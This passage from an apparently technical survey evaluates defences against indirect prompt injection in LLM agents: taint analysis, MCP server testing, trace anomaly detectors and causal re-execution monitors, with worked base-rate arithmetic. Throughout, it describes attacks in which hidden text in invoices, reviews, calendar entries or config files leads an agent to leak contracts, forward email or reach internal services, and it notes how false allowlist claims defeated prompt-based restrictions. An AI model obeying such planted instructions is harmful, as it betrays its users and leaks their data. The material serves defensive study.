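TaintP2X can report a path only if it ends at a function on its list. Suppose the finance assistant also calls the company's own `release_payment` function. If the function's source code is available and contains a listed network request, TaintP2X may follow the data to that request. If the function belongs to a library whose code isn't available, TaintP2X can't follow the data further and raises no alarm unless the developers add `release_payment` to the list.

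*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a related tool called AgentSecGraph. It also starts from predefined operations and does not discover unlisted ones. For each operation, it collects evidence about where the data comes from and what might restrict it. For example, three agent tools may contain the same function for running a command. One passes on the agent's input, another replaces the input with a fixed value, and a third checks the input against a list of allowed commands. A scanner that only looked for the function would raise the same alarm for all three.

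AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories. It found evidence that outside data might reach the operation in 41% of cases, and signs of a protective check in 13%. Cui reproduced 22 of the behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting a decision, and Cui did not class the other 20 as vulnerabilities because of some protection or limit on use. These 22 were not a random sample, so they do not give a rate for the whole collection, but they show that a program can pass an agent's input to a powerful function and still be reasonably safe.

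### Confirming a path by running it

Running the program can show whether a path is usable. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines static analysis with such a test for MCP servers. Its static stage treats each tool's inputs as untrusted and follows them to functions that run commands, open files or send network requests. It also identifies which tool contains the path, because calling the wrong tool in the test would reveal nothing.

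VIPER-MCP then starts the server in isolation and connects an agent to it. A language model writes prompts meant to make the agent call the vulnerable tool with a harmful value. Monitoring code inside the server records whether the value reaches the dangerous function, and the system uses this record to revise the prompt and try again. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per server, including less than 90 seconds for the static stage.

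Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They counted a vulnerability only if the attack had a visible effect in the test. By the time of writing, 67 had received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for security flaws. They also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers found (of 130) | Harmless servers flagged (of 130) |
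|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 | 32 |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had already discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it found 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Sun and colleagues attribute the 10 misses to flaw types that VIPER-MCP does not check for, such as SQL injection. The absence of false alarms is plausible, since the system reports a flaw only after detecting that data has reached the dangerous function. Cisco's scanner assesses a server from its tool descriptions and settings, which may not reveal a flaw in the code.

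The agents often changed a suspicious value into a harmless one before calling the tool, so many early attempts failed. When Sun and colleagues removed the scoring that selects the most promising prompts, VIPER-MCP found only 77 of the 130 vulnerable servers. A few failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a path is safe.

The test agent received its prompts directly, as if from a user. An instruction hidden in a document could also fail if the agent did not follow it. A confirmed path shows that the server is vulnerable, but not how often an indirect injection would succeed.

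### Checking the action in the application

Developers can fix such a path by adding a check between the model's answer and the dangerous function. In the finance assistant, the model writes the whole command, so a parameterised query would not help. The safer version below has the model choose from a short list of queries instead.

```python
QUERIES = {
    "total": "select sum(amount) from invoices where supplier = %s",
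    "latest": "select max(issued) from invoices where supplier = %s",
}

def answer(question, user):
    name, supplier = choose_query(question)    # the model's answer
    if name not in QUERIES:
        raise ValueError("unknown query")
    if supplier not in user.suppliers:         # taken from the user's account
        raise PermissionError("no access to this supplier")
    cursor.execute(QUERIES[name], [supplier])
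    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The model can still choose the wrong query or the wrong supplier, but it can no longer delete records or read another department's invoices. The program gets the user's permissions from the account, so no text in the prompt can change them. But the assistant can answer only the questions its developers expected.

For gpt-engineer, He and colleagues recommend resolving a file's real location before checking that it is inside the project folder, and asking a person to approve the change. For AnyNode, they recommend replacing the block list with a list of permitted functions, or running the code in a sandbox. They also warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can misuse a permitted tool. Many of the developers whose code they examined had no protection.

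Some developers put the restriction in the prompt instead. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tried this in TicketOracle, a test application they built to study how an attacker can make an assistant send requests from inside a server. Its assistant answers questions about concerts and has one tool, which can fetch any web address by sending a request from the application's own server. The server also runs an administration service that accepts requests only from the same machine, so the assistant can contact it but an outsider cannot do so directly. This makes the assistant a "confused deputy" in the sense David C describes.

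Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried five attacks on seven models. In four, the attacker typed instructions into the chat to make the assistant probe the server, read private user records, or delete data with or without a visible confirmation. In the fifth, the attacker hid the instructions in a concert review, and the assistant read them when another user asked about that concert. How easily the attacks worked on the same application varied substantially from model to model.

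They ran the attacks with an ordinary system prompt and with a hardened one that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The instructions in the review included a false claim that the administration service had been added to the list. A list in the prompt is vulnerable to this trick because the model receives the list and the false claim in the same context. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also cite work by Pedro and colleagues on database assistants, in which injections got past prompts that prohibited dangerous commands.

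If the application's code checked the address, a false announcement could not change the list. A simpler fix would be to let the tool accept only a concert's number and have the application build the address. TicketOracle had no check because its designers made it vulnerable on purpose, so the test doesn't show how common the flaw is in real applications.

### Harm through permitted tools

The main limit of all these methods is that they can't detect injected sentences or identify the document that contains them. They find dangerous paths in a program, which developers can then fix.

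TaintP2X also works only on Python and has trouble with connections that a program makes while running. This could matter a lot for agents, because their frameworks often register tools dynamically and look them up by name when the model requests one. The path from the model's answer to the tool may then not appear in the source code. VIPER-MCP and Agent Audit avoid this problem by starting from the tool's inputs, which they assume an outsider can influence.

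An attack can also do harm without using any function in an unsafe way. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's public chatbot that looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. A visitor could obtain other people's email addresses and delivery details by asking about their orders. Parameterising the query would not have prevented this, and a taint analyser that accepted the parameterised query as safe would have raised no alarm, because the flaw was the missing check on who owned the order.

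Tools with broad powers pose a similar problem. Sun and colleagues do not count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run whatever command it receives. This is reasonable when looking for programming errors, but such a tool is also one of the most useful to an attacker who can influence the agent.

The invoice agent's email tool is powerful in the same way. TaintP2X lists a function for attaching files to emails as a sink, so it might report a path from the model to the attachment. That warning would apply equally to every attachment the agent emails for its user, because the program runs the same lines of code when it sends a supplier a remittance slip as when a hidden instruction makes the agent send the company's contracts to an outsider.

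## Learning an agent's normal sequence of actions: TraceAegis

A normal run of the invoice agent and a hijacked one leave different traces, even when both use the same code. Researchers in intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins in records of activity, have long compared such records with profiles of normal behaviour. Dorothy Denning (1987), in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, proposed building statistical profiles of each user's normal behaviour and reporting large departures from them. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs. They recorded a program's system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) in normal use and stored the short sequences that occurred. When someone exploited the program, it produced sequences that were not in the store.

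*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to an agent's tool calls. It learns from traces of normal runs which calls follow which and under what conditions, then checks new traces against this profile.

### Building the profile

TraceAegis reads the logs of a gateway, software that passes messages between an agent and its MCP servers. The logs contain the inputs and outputs of every tool call, in order. TraceAegis doesn't need the system prompt or the model's reasoning, which a company may be unable to get for an agent it didn't build.

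The paper's main example is an agent that directs patients to the right clinic department. It fetches a list of recognised symptom keywords, uses the patient's keywords to get recommended departments, and then calls each department's own tool to get a checklist for the visit. TraceAegis learns this agent's behaviour in five steps.

1. It collects traces of normal runs. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent might fetch the keywords, get the recommendations, and call the orthopaedics tool and then the psychiatry tool. In another run, it might call psychiatry first.
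2. It arranges the tools in levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has in any trace, and TraceAegis adjusts these positions until they fit all the traces. The keyword tool ends up on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. Orthopaedics and psychiatry each come third in one of the traces, so both go on level 3, which means that either can run first.
3. It splits each trace into units that contain one tool from each level. Both traces above produce the same two units: keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics; and keywords, recommendation, psychiatry.
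4. A language model turns each example of a unit into a rule. One patient's trace might give the rule that knee pain leads to orthopaedics.
5. The model merges the rules for the same unit. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule accepts knee pain or arm pain.

Splitting the traces reduces the number of examples TraceAegis needs. The clinic's 18 departments form 153 possible pairs, but 18 units are enough to describe a visit to any combination of departments.

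### Checking a new trace

TraceAegis splits a new trace into units in the same way and first checks their order. It raises an alarm if any unit is missing from the profile. If the profile contains all the units, a language model compares each unit's conditions with the merged rule, and TraceAegis raises an alarm if any condition doesn't match.

| Patient's complaint | Tools called | Order | Meaning |
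|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle pain and psychological discomfort | Keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics, psychiatry | Passes | Passes |
| Ankle pain | Orthopaedics, keywords, recommendation | Fails | Not checked |
| Foot pain | Keywords, recommendation, ear, nose and throat | Passes | Fails |

In the second row, the agent called a department before looking up any symptoms. In the third row, the sequence is familiar, but foot pain is not a reason to visit that department.

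When TraceAegis compares meanings, it treats two sets of conditions as a match if they have one item with a similar meaning, and extra items don't count against the trace. This avoids false alarms when patients describe the same problem in different words, but an abnormal detail may pass if it appears next to a normal one. In the merging step, the model drops conditions that appear in only a few examples, so a patient with a rare but genuine symptom could set off a false alarm.

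TraceAegis checks finished traces and refers suspicious ones for investigation, so it can't stop an attack in progress.

### What the tests contained

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on a procurement agent for a car manufacturer. The procurement agent finds the division responsible for a purchase, works out the budget size and purchasing method, and submits the request with the matching tool. For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces.

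Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence of calls. The researchers produced these by giving the agent requests outside its purpose, such as searching for sensitive files, or by putting malicious instructions in tool results. The other half have a familiar sequence with the wrong content. For example, the recommendation tool might refer a patient with back pain to psychiatry, or a user might send a supplier audit request to the equipment division.

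Only the malicious tool results are indirect prompt injections. The paper doesn't report how many there are, but they make up at most half of the anomalies. The rest are misuse by the agent's own user or plain errors, so high recall on this benchmark doesn't show what share of injections TraceAegis would catch.

The paper also doesn't give the number of benign traces in the test, but its results fit a balanced set of 300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. With the model GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic task, TraceAegis found 291 of the 300 anomalies, a recall of 0.970. Its precision of 0.927 then implies about 23 false alarms. With 300 benign traces, the accuracy (the share of all traces it classified correctly) would be

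$$\frac{291 + 277}{600} = 0.947,$$

which is the figure in the paper. With all 1,300 benign traces, it would have been 0.980. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors and also put the share of anomalies in this test at about 50%.

### Results

The models in the table below wrote and applied TraceAegis's rules. The false alarms are calculated from the paper's precision figures, assuming 300 benign traces per task.

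| Model used by TraceAegis | Clinic anomalies found (of 300) | Clinic false alarms (of 300) | Procurement anomalies found (of 300) | Procurement false alarms (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 280 | 108 | 214 | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 291 | 23 | 280 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 282 | 47 | 259 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 290 | about 25 | 279 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 289 | 10 | 280 | 21 |

On the procurement task, TraceAegis found all 150 anomalies with unfamiliar sequences with every model. It found fewer of the 150 anomalies with familiar sequences, between 64 and 130 depending on the model. This is expected, since the order check is mostly a lookup in a profile, while the check on meaning depends on the language model's judgement.

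Liu and colleagues also had each model judge the traces without a profile. TraceAegis found more anomalies than the model alone in all ten comparisons, often by a wide margin. GPT-OSS-120B found 147 of the procurement anomalies alone and 280 when TraceAegis used it. But TraceAegis raised more false alarms in five of the ten comparisons. On the clinic task, GPT-OSS-120B raised about 6 false alarms alone and 23 as part of TraceAegis.

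The researchers then removed each of the system's two main parts and repeated the clinic test.

| Version | Recall, GPT-OSS-120B | Precision, GPT-OSS-120B | Recall, DeepSeek-V3 | Precision, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.0% | 92.7% | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| Without levels | 57.7% | 43.9% | 90.3% | 65.0% |
| Without rules | 92.0% | 86.5% | 91.7% | 89.9% |

Removing the levels worsened the results the most. Without them, TraceAegis can't split a trace into units, so the language model has to write a single rule to cover a visit to several departments. In the paper's example, the model mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology and left out part of the oncology visit.

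The version without rules is harder to interpret. With GPT-OSS-120B, it still found 276 anomalies, which must include at least 126 of the 150 with familiar sequences, though an order check alone should have missed those. It also raised about 43 false alarms instead of 23, and removing one of two checks should never add alarms. Something must have replaced the rules in this version, but the paper doesn't explain what.

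The benchmark may also be easier than it looks because benign and abnormal traces differ in length. On the clinic task, benign traces average 4.67 calls, unfamiliar sequences 3.41, and familiar sequences with the wrong content 6.63. A detector that only counted calls might have done reasonably well, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

### The company red-team test

In the test closest to a real injection, a technology company's red team (people who attack their own organisation's systems to test them) targeted an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. The agent normally gathers background information, prepares it, analyses the code, checks its findings at runtime and writes a report.

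The red team altered a configuration file in a repository that the agent would read. In one type of attack, the file caused the agent to write its report before the runtime check. In the other, the agent ran a script where it would normally have used a link to existing code. TraceAegis detected both types of attack. It detected 132 of 140 crafted anomalies in the sequence of calls, or 94.3%.

The paper calls this figure accuracy, but it is recall, because all 140 cases were anomalies. The researchers don't report how many harmless traces they checked or how many false alarms TraceAegis raised, and they ran the attacks in an authorised sandbox. The test therefore shows that TraceAegis can detect injections that rearrange a real workflow, but not how it would perform in daily use.

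### Why most alarms would be false

About half the traces in the test seem to have been abnormal, but hostile traces would probably be much rarer in a company's logs. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

With GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic task, $r$ is 0.970 and $f$ is 23/300, or 7.7%. Suppose 10 of 10,000 traces are hostile and both rates stay the same. TraceAegis would raise about 10 real alarms and, by flagging 7.7% of the 9,990 harmless traces, about 766 false ones. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 65 hours to check them all.

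| Share of traces that are hostile | Real alarms per 10,000 traces | False alarms per 10,000 traces | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 383 | 92.7% |
| 10% | 970 | 690 | 58.4% |
| 1% | 97 | 759 | 11.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 766 | 1.3% |

Stefan Axelsson (2000) described this problem for ordinary intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is assuming that an accurate detector's alarm is probably real, without considering how rare attacks are.

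For half the alarms to be real at a base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. A test with 300 benign traces is too small to show that, because even if TraceAegis had raised no false alarms, the true rate could have been as high as 1%. Supporting a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign traces without a false alarm.

At this base rate, GPT-OSS-120B would have higher precision without the profile, about 3.7%, but would find 8 of the 10 hostile traces instead of all or nearly all of them. The better choice depends on how many alarms the company can investigate.

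The 0.1% is an illustration, because nobody knows the real rate. The calculation also counts every anomaly not caused by an attack as wasted effort, but a clinic would want to know if its agent had mistakenly sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Many false alarms could also have the same cause, such as a legitimate sequence missing from the profile, and an operator could fix them all at once.

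Abbasi and colleagues measured how well several other detectors work when attacks are rare. None of the eleven evaluations they audited had varied the share of attacks, which ranged from about 16% to 86% in tests that mixed harmless and abnormal traces. They tested the detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent traces. One simple statistical detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a random attacked trace above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. If 2% of traces were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real.

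The detector's precision also depended on how hard the harmless traces were to classify. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless traces but 39% of a set designed to be hard, so at the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless traces were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard. The TraceAegis benchmark doesn't separate its harmless traces by difficulty, so TraceAegis's false-positive rate could be quite different for a clinic with more complicated patients.

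### Agents without a fixed workflow

TraceAegis works best when the order of tool calls follows the structure of the task. In the clinic, each department has its own tool, and the agent moves from symptoms to recommendations to checklists without going back.

The invoice agent uses a few general tools repeatedly. Since it reads files both before and after searching, the published algorithm would put reading and searching on the same level and ignore their order. Checking the order wouldn't help much anyway, because an agent stealing contracts could also read a file, search, read another file and send an email.

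Only the check on meaning could catch the theft. The profile might contain rules that the agent searches for purchase orders and emails suppliers, so a search for contracts followed by an email to a stranger would break them. But TraceAegis would raise the same alarm the first time a user asked the agent to send a contract to the company's lawyers. The gateway logs don't include the user's request, so TraceAegis would have trouble telling that legitimate email from a theft.

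Fixed rules have the same problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied rules about risky actions to recorded runs from the AgentDojo test environment. The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), because ordinary tasks also involve sending email and moving money. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, compares each action with the user's request rather than with past behaviour. A language model judges each new action given the request and the earlier actions, and the monitor raises an alarm if the action seems to serve some other goal. It needs no profile, and because it doesn't read the tool results, the injected text never reaches it directly.

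Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo traces with two models. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked traces and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked traces and 3.8% of harmless ones. If 2% of traces were hijacked, about one alarm in ten would be real with Llama and one in three with Claude. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless traces, so only one alarm in nineteen would be real at the same 2% rate. The AgentDojo results may be a bit optimistic because Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck on that benchmark.

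A profile can also include the source of each value in a tool call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records whether a value came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one, and blocks actions that don't fit known legitimate runs. (AgentSentry without the hyphen is a separate system that re-runs a step to find its cause.) For the invoice agent, this record could show whether an email address was typed by the user or came from an invoice.

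### When the profile goes out of date

A profile describes the agent as it was when the traces were collected. If the clinic opens a nineteenth department, its tool won't appear in any known unit, so TraceAegis will flag every visit to it until someone updates the profile. Switching the agent to a new model could also cause false alarms if that model does the same tasks in a different order. The results above don't show how serious this would be, because they compare models that run the detector, not models that run the agent.

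Old behaviour can also stay in the profile too long. Liu and colleagues designed the profile so that new traces can add relationships between tools but never remove them. If the clinic stopped using one of its tools, calls to that tool would still look normal. An attack that went unnoticed while the company was collecting its normal traces would also continue to look normal.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar tools by hiding tool names from detectors they had trained on AgentDrift. One detector, a small neural network that processed the sequence of tools, had a false-positive rate of 4.5% when all the tools were familiar and 73.7% when none were. When roughly half were unfamiliar, it no longer outperformed the simpler statistical detector.

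The researchers fixed this fairly easily by randomly hiding some tool names during training, so that the network learned what to do with an unknown tool. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, however many names they hid in the test. These detectors had learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless traces, so the figures don't apply directly to TraceAegis. Its order check has no equivalent of this fix, because it flags anything it hasn't seen.

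The detectors did worse on a new set of agents. None of those trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo traces better than chance, though some were nearly perfect on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues think the near-perfect ones had partly learned how the data were generated. For example, each kind of trace in AgentDrift had its own template. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also mentions an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that raised false alarms on 66.7% of benign data.

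Some researchers therefore limit such detectors to predictable agents. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents a behavioural firewall for agents with structured workflows. According to Abbasi and colleagues, it is the only one of the eleven detectors that was tested against attackers who adapt to the defence. It was also tested on harmless traffic after 20% of the tools had been replaced.

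### Skynet: several kinds of normal behaviour

Normal behaviour varies, so the detector in *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns many patterns at once. It turns each run into a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a plan or a tool call, and the edges show which step came next, which agent delegated work to another, and where data went.

Skynet trains only on harmless runs and altered copies it makes of them. Some copies have changes that shouldn't matter, such as two independent steps in a different order. Others break one feature of normal work, for example by drawing data from an unusual source or repeating a step too many times. Two neural networks, one for the content of the steps and one for the structure of the graph, learn to place a run close to its harmless copies and far from the broken ones.

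Skynet then groups the harmless runs into 150 clusters. The anomaly score of a new run $G$ is its squared distance to the nearest cluster centre,

$$S(G) = \min_k \lVert z(G) - c_k \rVert^2,$$

where $z(G)$ is the position the networks give the run and $c_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that fewer than 1% of harmless training runs would exceed it. When they replaced the 150 clusters with one, recall fell from 94.8% to 65.6% at the same false-positive rate, which supports the idea that normal behaviour has many forms.

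They compared Skynet with several other detectors, including their own run of TraceAegis, on three public collections of abnormal runs.

| Collection | Abnormal runs | Found by Skynet | Found by TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (attacks) | 111 | 100% | 96.4% |
| AgentErrorBench (ordinary failures) | 200 | 100% | 94.5% |
| ATBench (attacks and failures) | 497 | 82.7% | 34.6% |

Skynet flagged 0.89% of the harmless runs and TraceAegis 3.38%. Skynet's lead over TraceAegis on ATBench may come partly from the choice of task, since TraceAegis was designed for agents with a stable workflow.

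The harmless runs, which involved household tasks in a text game, simulated science experiments and online shopping, came from different sources than the abnormal ones. A detector could therefore score well by recognising an unfamiliar collection, much as the detectors trained on AgentDrift may have learned its templates. The first two collections of abnormal runs look suspiciously easy, because another detector, Guardian, also found every run in both, with a false-positive rate of 0.18%. It found only 18.3% of the abnormal runs in ATBench. Harmless runs from the same sources as the attacks would have made a better test.

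Skynet found 74% of the 77 indirect prompt injections in ATBench, its lowest recall for any type of attack or failure there. Zhang and colleagues explain that these runs look most like harmless ones and recommend adding checks on content. At the earlier base rate of 10 injections in 10,000 runs, Skynet would catch about 7 injections and raise 89 false alarms, a precision of about 8%, which is much better than 1%. But its false-alarm rate of 0.89% is based on only 5 false alarms in 562 runs, so the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2%.

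Unlike TraceAegis, Skynet can score a run after every step, with an average delay of about a tenth of a second or less. That could be fast enough to stop an attack, but the Skynet paper reports accuracy only for whole runs, so it isn't clear how early the alarms would come. Tests of fixed rules on AgentDojo suggest that early detection is difficult. Across 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4%, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%.

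### Watching the operating system

A gateway records only the tool calls that pass through it. If an agent runs a script through a shell tool, the log may contain one call even though the script opens dozens of files and contacts several servers. The operating system handles all of these actions, so a monitor at that level can record them.

*AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind. It uses eBPF, a technology that runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. The monitor collects the agent's system calls. It also intercepts the agent's encrypted network traffic to find out what the agent was trying to do, because a list of opened files alone would be hard to connect to a task.

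*ActPlane* (2026) uses eBPF to enforce written policies on what an agent may do, without learning a profile. When an action breaks a policy, the agent gets an explanation so that it can try something else. In tests on 361 safety tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it and added 1.9–8.4% to the total running time. Written policies avoid false alarms about behaviour that is merely new, but someone has to write them. ActPlane also does not cover policies about file contents.

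Learned profiles can also use operating-system events. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) studies attacks that change an agent's own stored files, and includes a simple statistical profile of file writes. For each type of file and operation, the profile contains the average change in file size and the average time between writes (on a logarithmic scale) in clean runs. The score of a new write is

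$$\max\left(\frac{|s-\mu_s|}{\sigma_s}, \frac{|t-\mu_t|}{\sigma_t}\right),$$

where $s$ is the change in size, $t$ is the logarithm of the time since the last write, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations from the clean runs. (The full version also sets a minimum for $\sigma_s$.) A score of 2 or more counts as an anomaly. If both measurements followed a normal distribution and were independent, about 9% of harmless writes would reach that score, so the base-rate problem would be at least as bad as for TraceAegis.

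A hidden instruction could also make an agent save a false note of normal length at a normal time. The operating system would record the same program writing to the same file, just as it does when the agent saves a real note. To tell whether retrieved text caused the write, a detector would need other evidence, such as what the agent does when it repeats the step without that text.

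## Testing whether retrieved text caused an action: AgentSentry

Causal re-execution tests whether the user or a supplier's invoice prompted an agent to send an unusual email, which a profile of past behaviour cannot show. Before a tool call takes effect, the software restores the context, changes part of it, and has the model choose its next step again. If the model no longer makes the call after the software removes the commands from the invoice, the invoice probably caused it.

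This method needs no record of normal behaviour, but it does need extra model calls, because each test repeats a step.

### Changing the request or changing the text

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) re-runs the agent with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the retrieved text and carry out any instructions in it. Harmless text should lead to a summary and no tool calls. If both runs produce nearly the same tool call, the call evidently doesn't depend on the user's request, and MELON stops the agent. With the supplier's invoice, both runs would search for contracts.

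The re-run has no other task to do, so it may follow a hidden instruction several steps before the real run does. MELON therefore stores every call the re-runs propose and compares each new call from the real run with all of them. It compares calls by meaning instead of exact wording, and for emails it compares only the recipient.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. It keeps the user's request and has a language model rewrite the retrieved text in a weaker form. The rewriting turns anything formatted like a tool call into ordinary prose, and turns orders addressed to the reader into statements about what the text contains. If a proposed call doesn't appear in the re-run with the weaker text, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. The agent still works from the original text, because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues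 gave the agent only the rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of harmless tasks instead of 70.6%.

AgentSentry, first released in February 2026, makes both kinds of change.

| Method | Change in the re-run | Sign of an injection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Replaces the request | The same call appears again | Stops the agent |
| AttriGuard | Weakens the retrieved text | The call disappears | Blocks the call |
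| AgentSentry | Replaces the request, removes commands from the text, or both | Mainly, the call disappears when the commands do | Cleans the text and continues |

### AgentSentry's four runs

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs the following check after a tool result has entered the context and before the agent's next action takes effect.

1. It saves the user's request, the retrieved text and the rest of the context.
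2. It records the action that the agent proposes with everything unchanged.
3. It replaces the user's request with a fixed audit question, which asks whether the retrieved text is trying to direct the agent. If so, the model has to quote the commands and propose the action they call for.
4. It deletes the quoted commands from a copy of the text and keeps everything else.
5. It repeats both runs with the cleaned text.

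The re-runs use the stored tool results and never carry out a tool call, so they can't send or delete anything. Suppose the invoice agent has just read the invoice with the white text and proposes to search for contracts. The four runs might turn out like this.

| User's message | Invoice text | Proposed next step |
|---|---|---|
| The real request | Full | Search for contracts |
| The audit question | Full | Search for contracts |
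| The audit question | Cleaned | None |
| The real request | Cleaned | Search for the purchase order |

AgentSentry turns these outcomes into four scores. Let $p(a \mid \text{request, full})$ be the share of runs that propose action $a$ when the model receives the real request and the full text, and likewise for the other combinations. If $a$ is the pending action and $m$ is the action proposed in answer to the audit question, then

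$$
\begin{aligned}
U &= p(a \mid \text{request, full}) - p(a \mid \text{audit, full}),\\
M &= p(m \mid \text{audit, full}) - p(m \mid \text{audit, cleaned}),\\
R &= p(a \mid \text{request, cleaned}) - p(a \mid \text{audit, cleaned}),\\
L &= p(a \mid \text{request, full}) - p(a \mid \text{request, cleaned}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Zhang and colleagues ran each combination once, so every share is 0 or 1.

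| Score | What it measures | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| $U$ | Whether the action depends on the user's request | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| $M$ | Whether the commands account for the action in the audit run | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| $R$ | Whether the action depends on the request once the commands are gone | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| $L$ | Whether the pending action disappears with the commands, although the request stays | 1 − 0 = 1 |

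$L$ is the most direct test of the hidden instruction, because it changes only the retrieved text. AgentSentry records $R$ for later analysis but doesn't use it to raise alarms.

### When it raises an alarm

Any one of three rules can raise an alarm. The first does so when both $L$ and $M$ are positive, as they are for the invoice. A positive $L$ is not enough alone, because AgentSentry treats two calls as the same only if all their arguments match, so a harmless email that the model worded differently the second time would also give $L = 1$.

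The second rule looks for influence that builds up over three steps. It fits a straight line to the last three values of $U$ and another to the last three values of $M$. If $\beta_U$ and $\beta_M$ are the slopes, the risk is

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max(-\beta_U, 0) + \max(\beta_M, 0)\right).$$

AgentSentry raises an alarm if $T$ is at least 0.25 and $M$ was positive in at least one of the three steps. The third rule covers delayed attacks. It applies when the agent is about to take an action with an outside effect, such as sending an email, and the audit run proposed exactly the same action within the previous three steps.

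In one test, the user asked the agent only to arrange a lunch, but a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email. The audit question exposed the instruction at the first step. AgentSentry still allowed the agent's next two actions, looking up a contact and creating the lunch event, because both remained after cleaning. At the third step, the agent proposed reading the unread email. That action disappeared after cleaning, and the first rule raised an alarm.

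The second rule can raise an alarm even when the pending action doesn't depend on the commands. In a travel-planning test, hidden text in hotel reviews contained a command to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer. Cleaning did not change the agent's next action, a legitimate search for London reviews. The rule still raised an alarm because $M$ had risen from 0 to 1 over three steps, which makes $\beta_M = 0.5$ and $T = 0.25$. The alarm kept the recommendation out of the answer, but it responded to the presence of a command, much as a text classifier would.

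### Cleaning the text and continuing

After an alarm, AgentSentry puts the cleaned text into the real context and usually takes the action from the run with the real request and the cleaned text. The invoice agent would search for the purchase order, and the amount and due date would still be available. If that run didn't produce a useful action, AgentSentry asks the model for another.

Before the agent takes an action with an outside effect, AgentSentry checks that the operator's policy permits the tool. It also checks that each sensitive argument, such as a recipient, comes from the user's request, trusted records or the cleaned text. If it finds no acceptable action, the agent replies without acting.

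Zhang and colleagues measured what cleaning contributes in 560 attacks on Qwen3-Max. The full system let no attack succeed and completed 92.3% of the user's tasks. A version that stopped when it raised an alarm, instead of cleaning, also let no attack succeed but completed only 55.4% of the tasks.

The cleaning depends on the language model identifying the right sentences when asked the audit question. If it identifies none, the full and cleaned texts are identical, so $L$ and $M$ are 0 and the agent proceeds. When the researchers replaced the audit question with a simple paraphrase of the request, 21.1% of the attacks succeeded, almost as many as with no cleaning (22.5%). AgentSentry therefore still relies on a language model to recognise commands, as a text classifier does, and uses the re-runs to help decide which of those commands need a response.

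### AgentDojo

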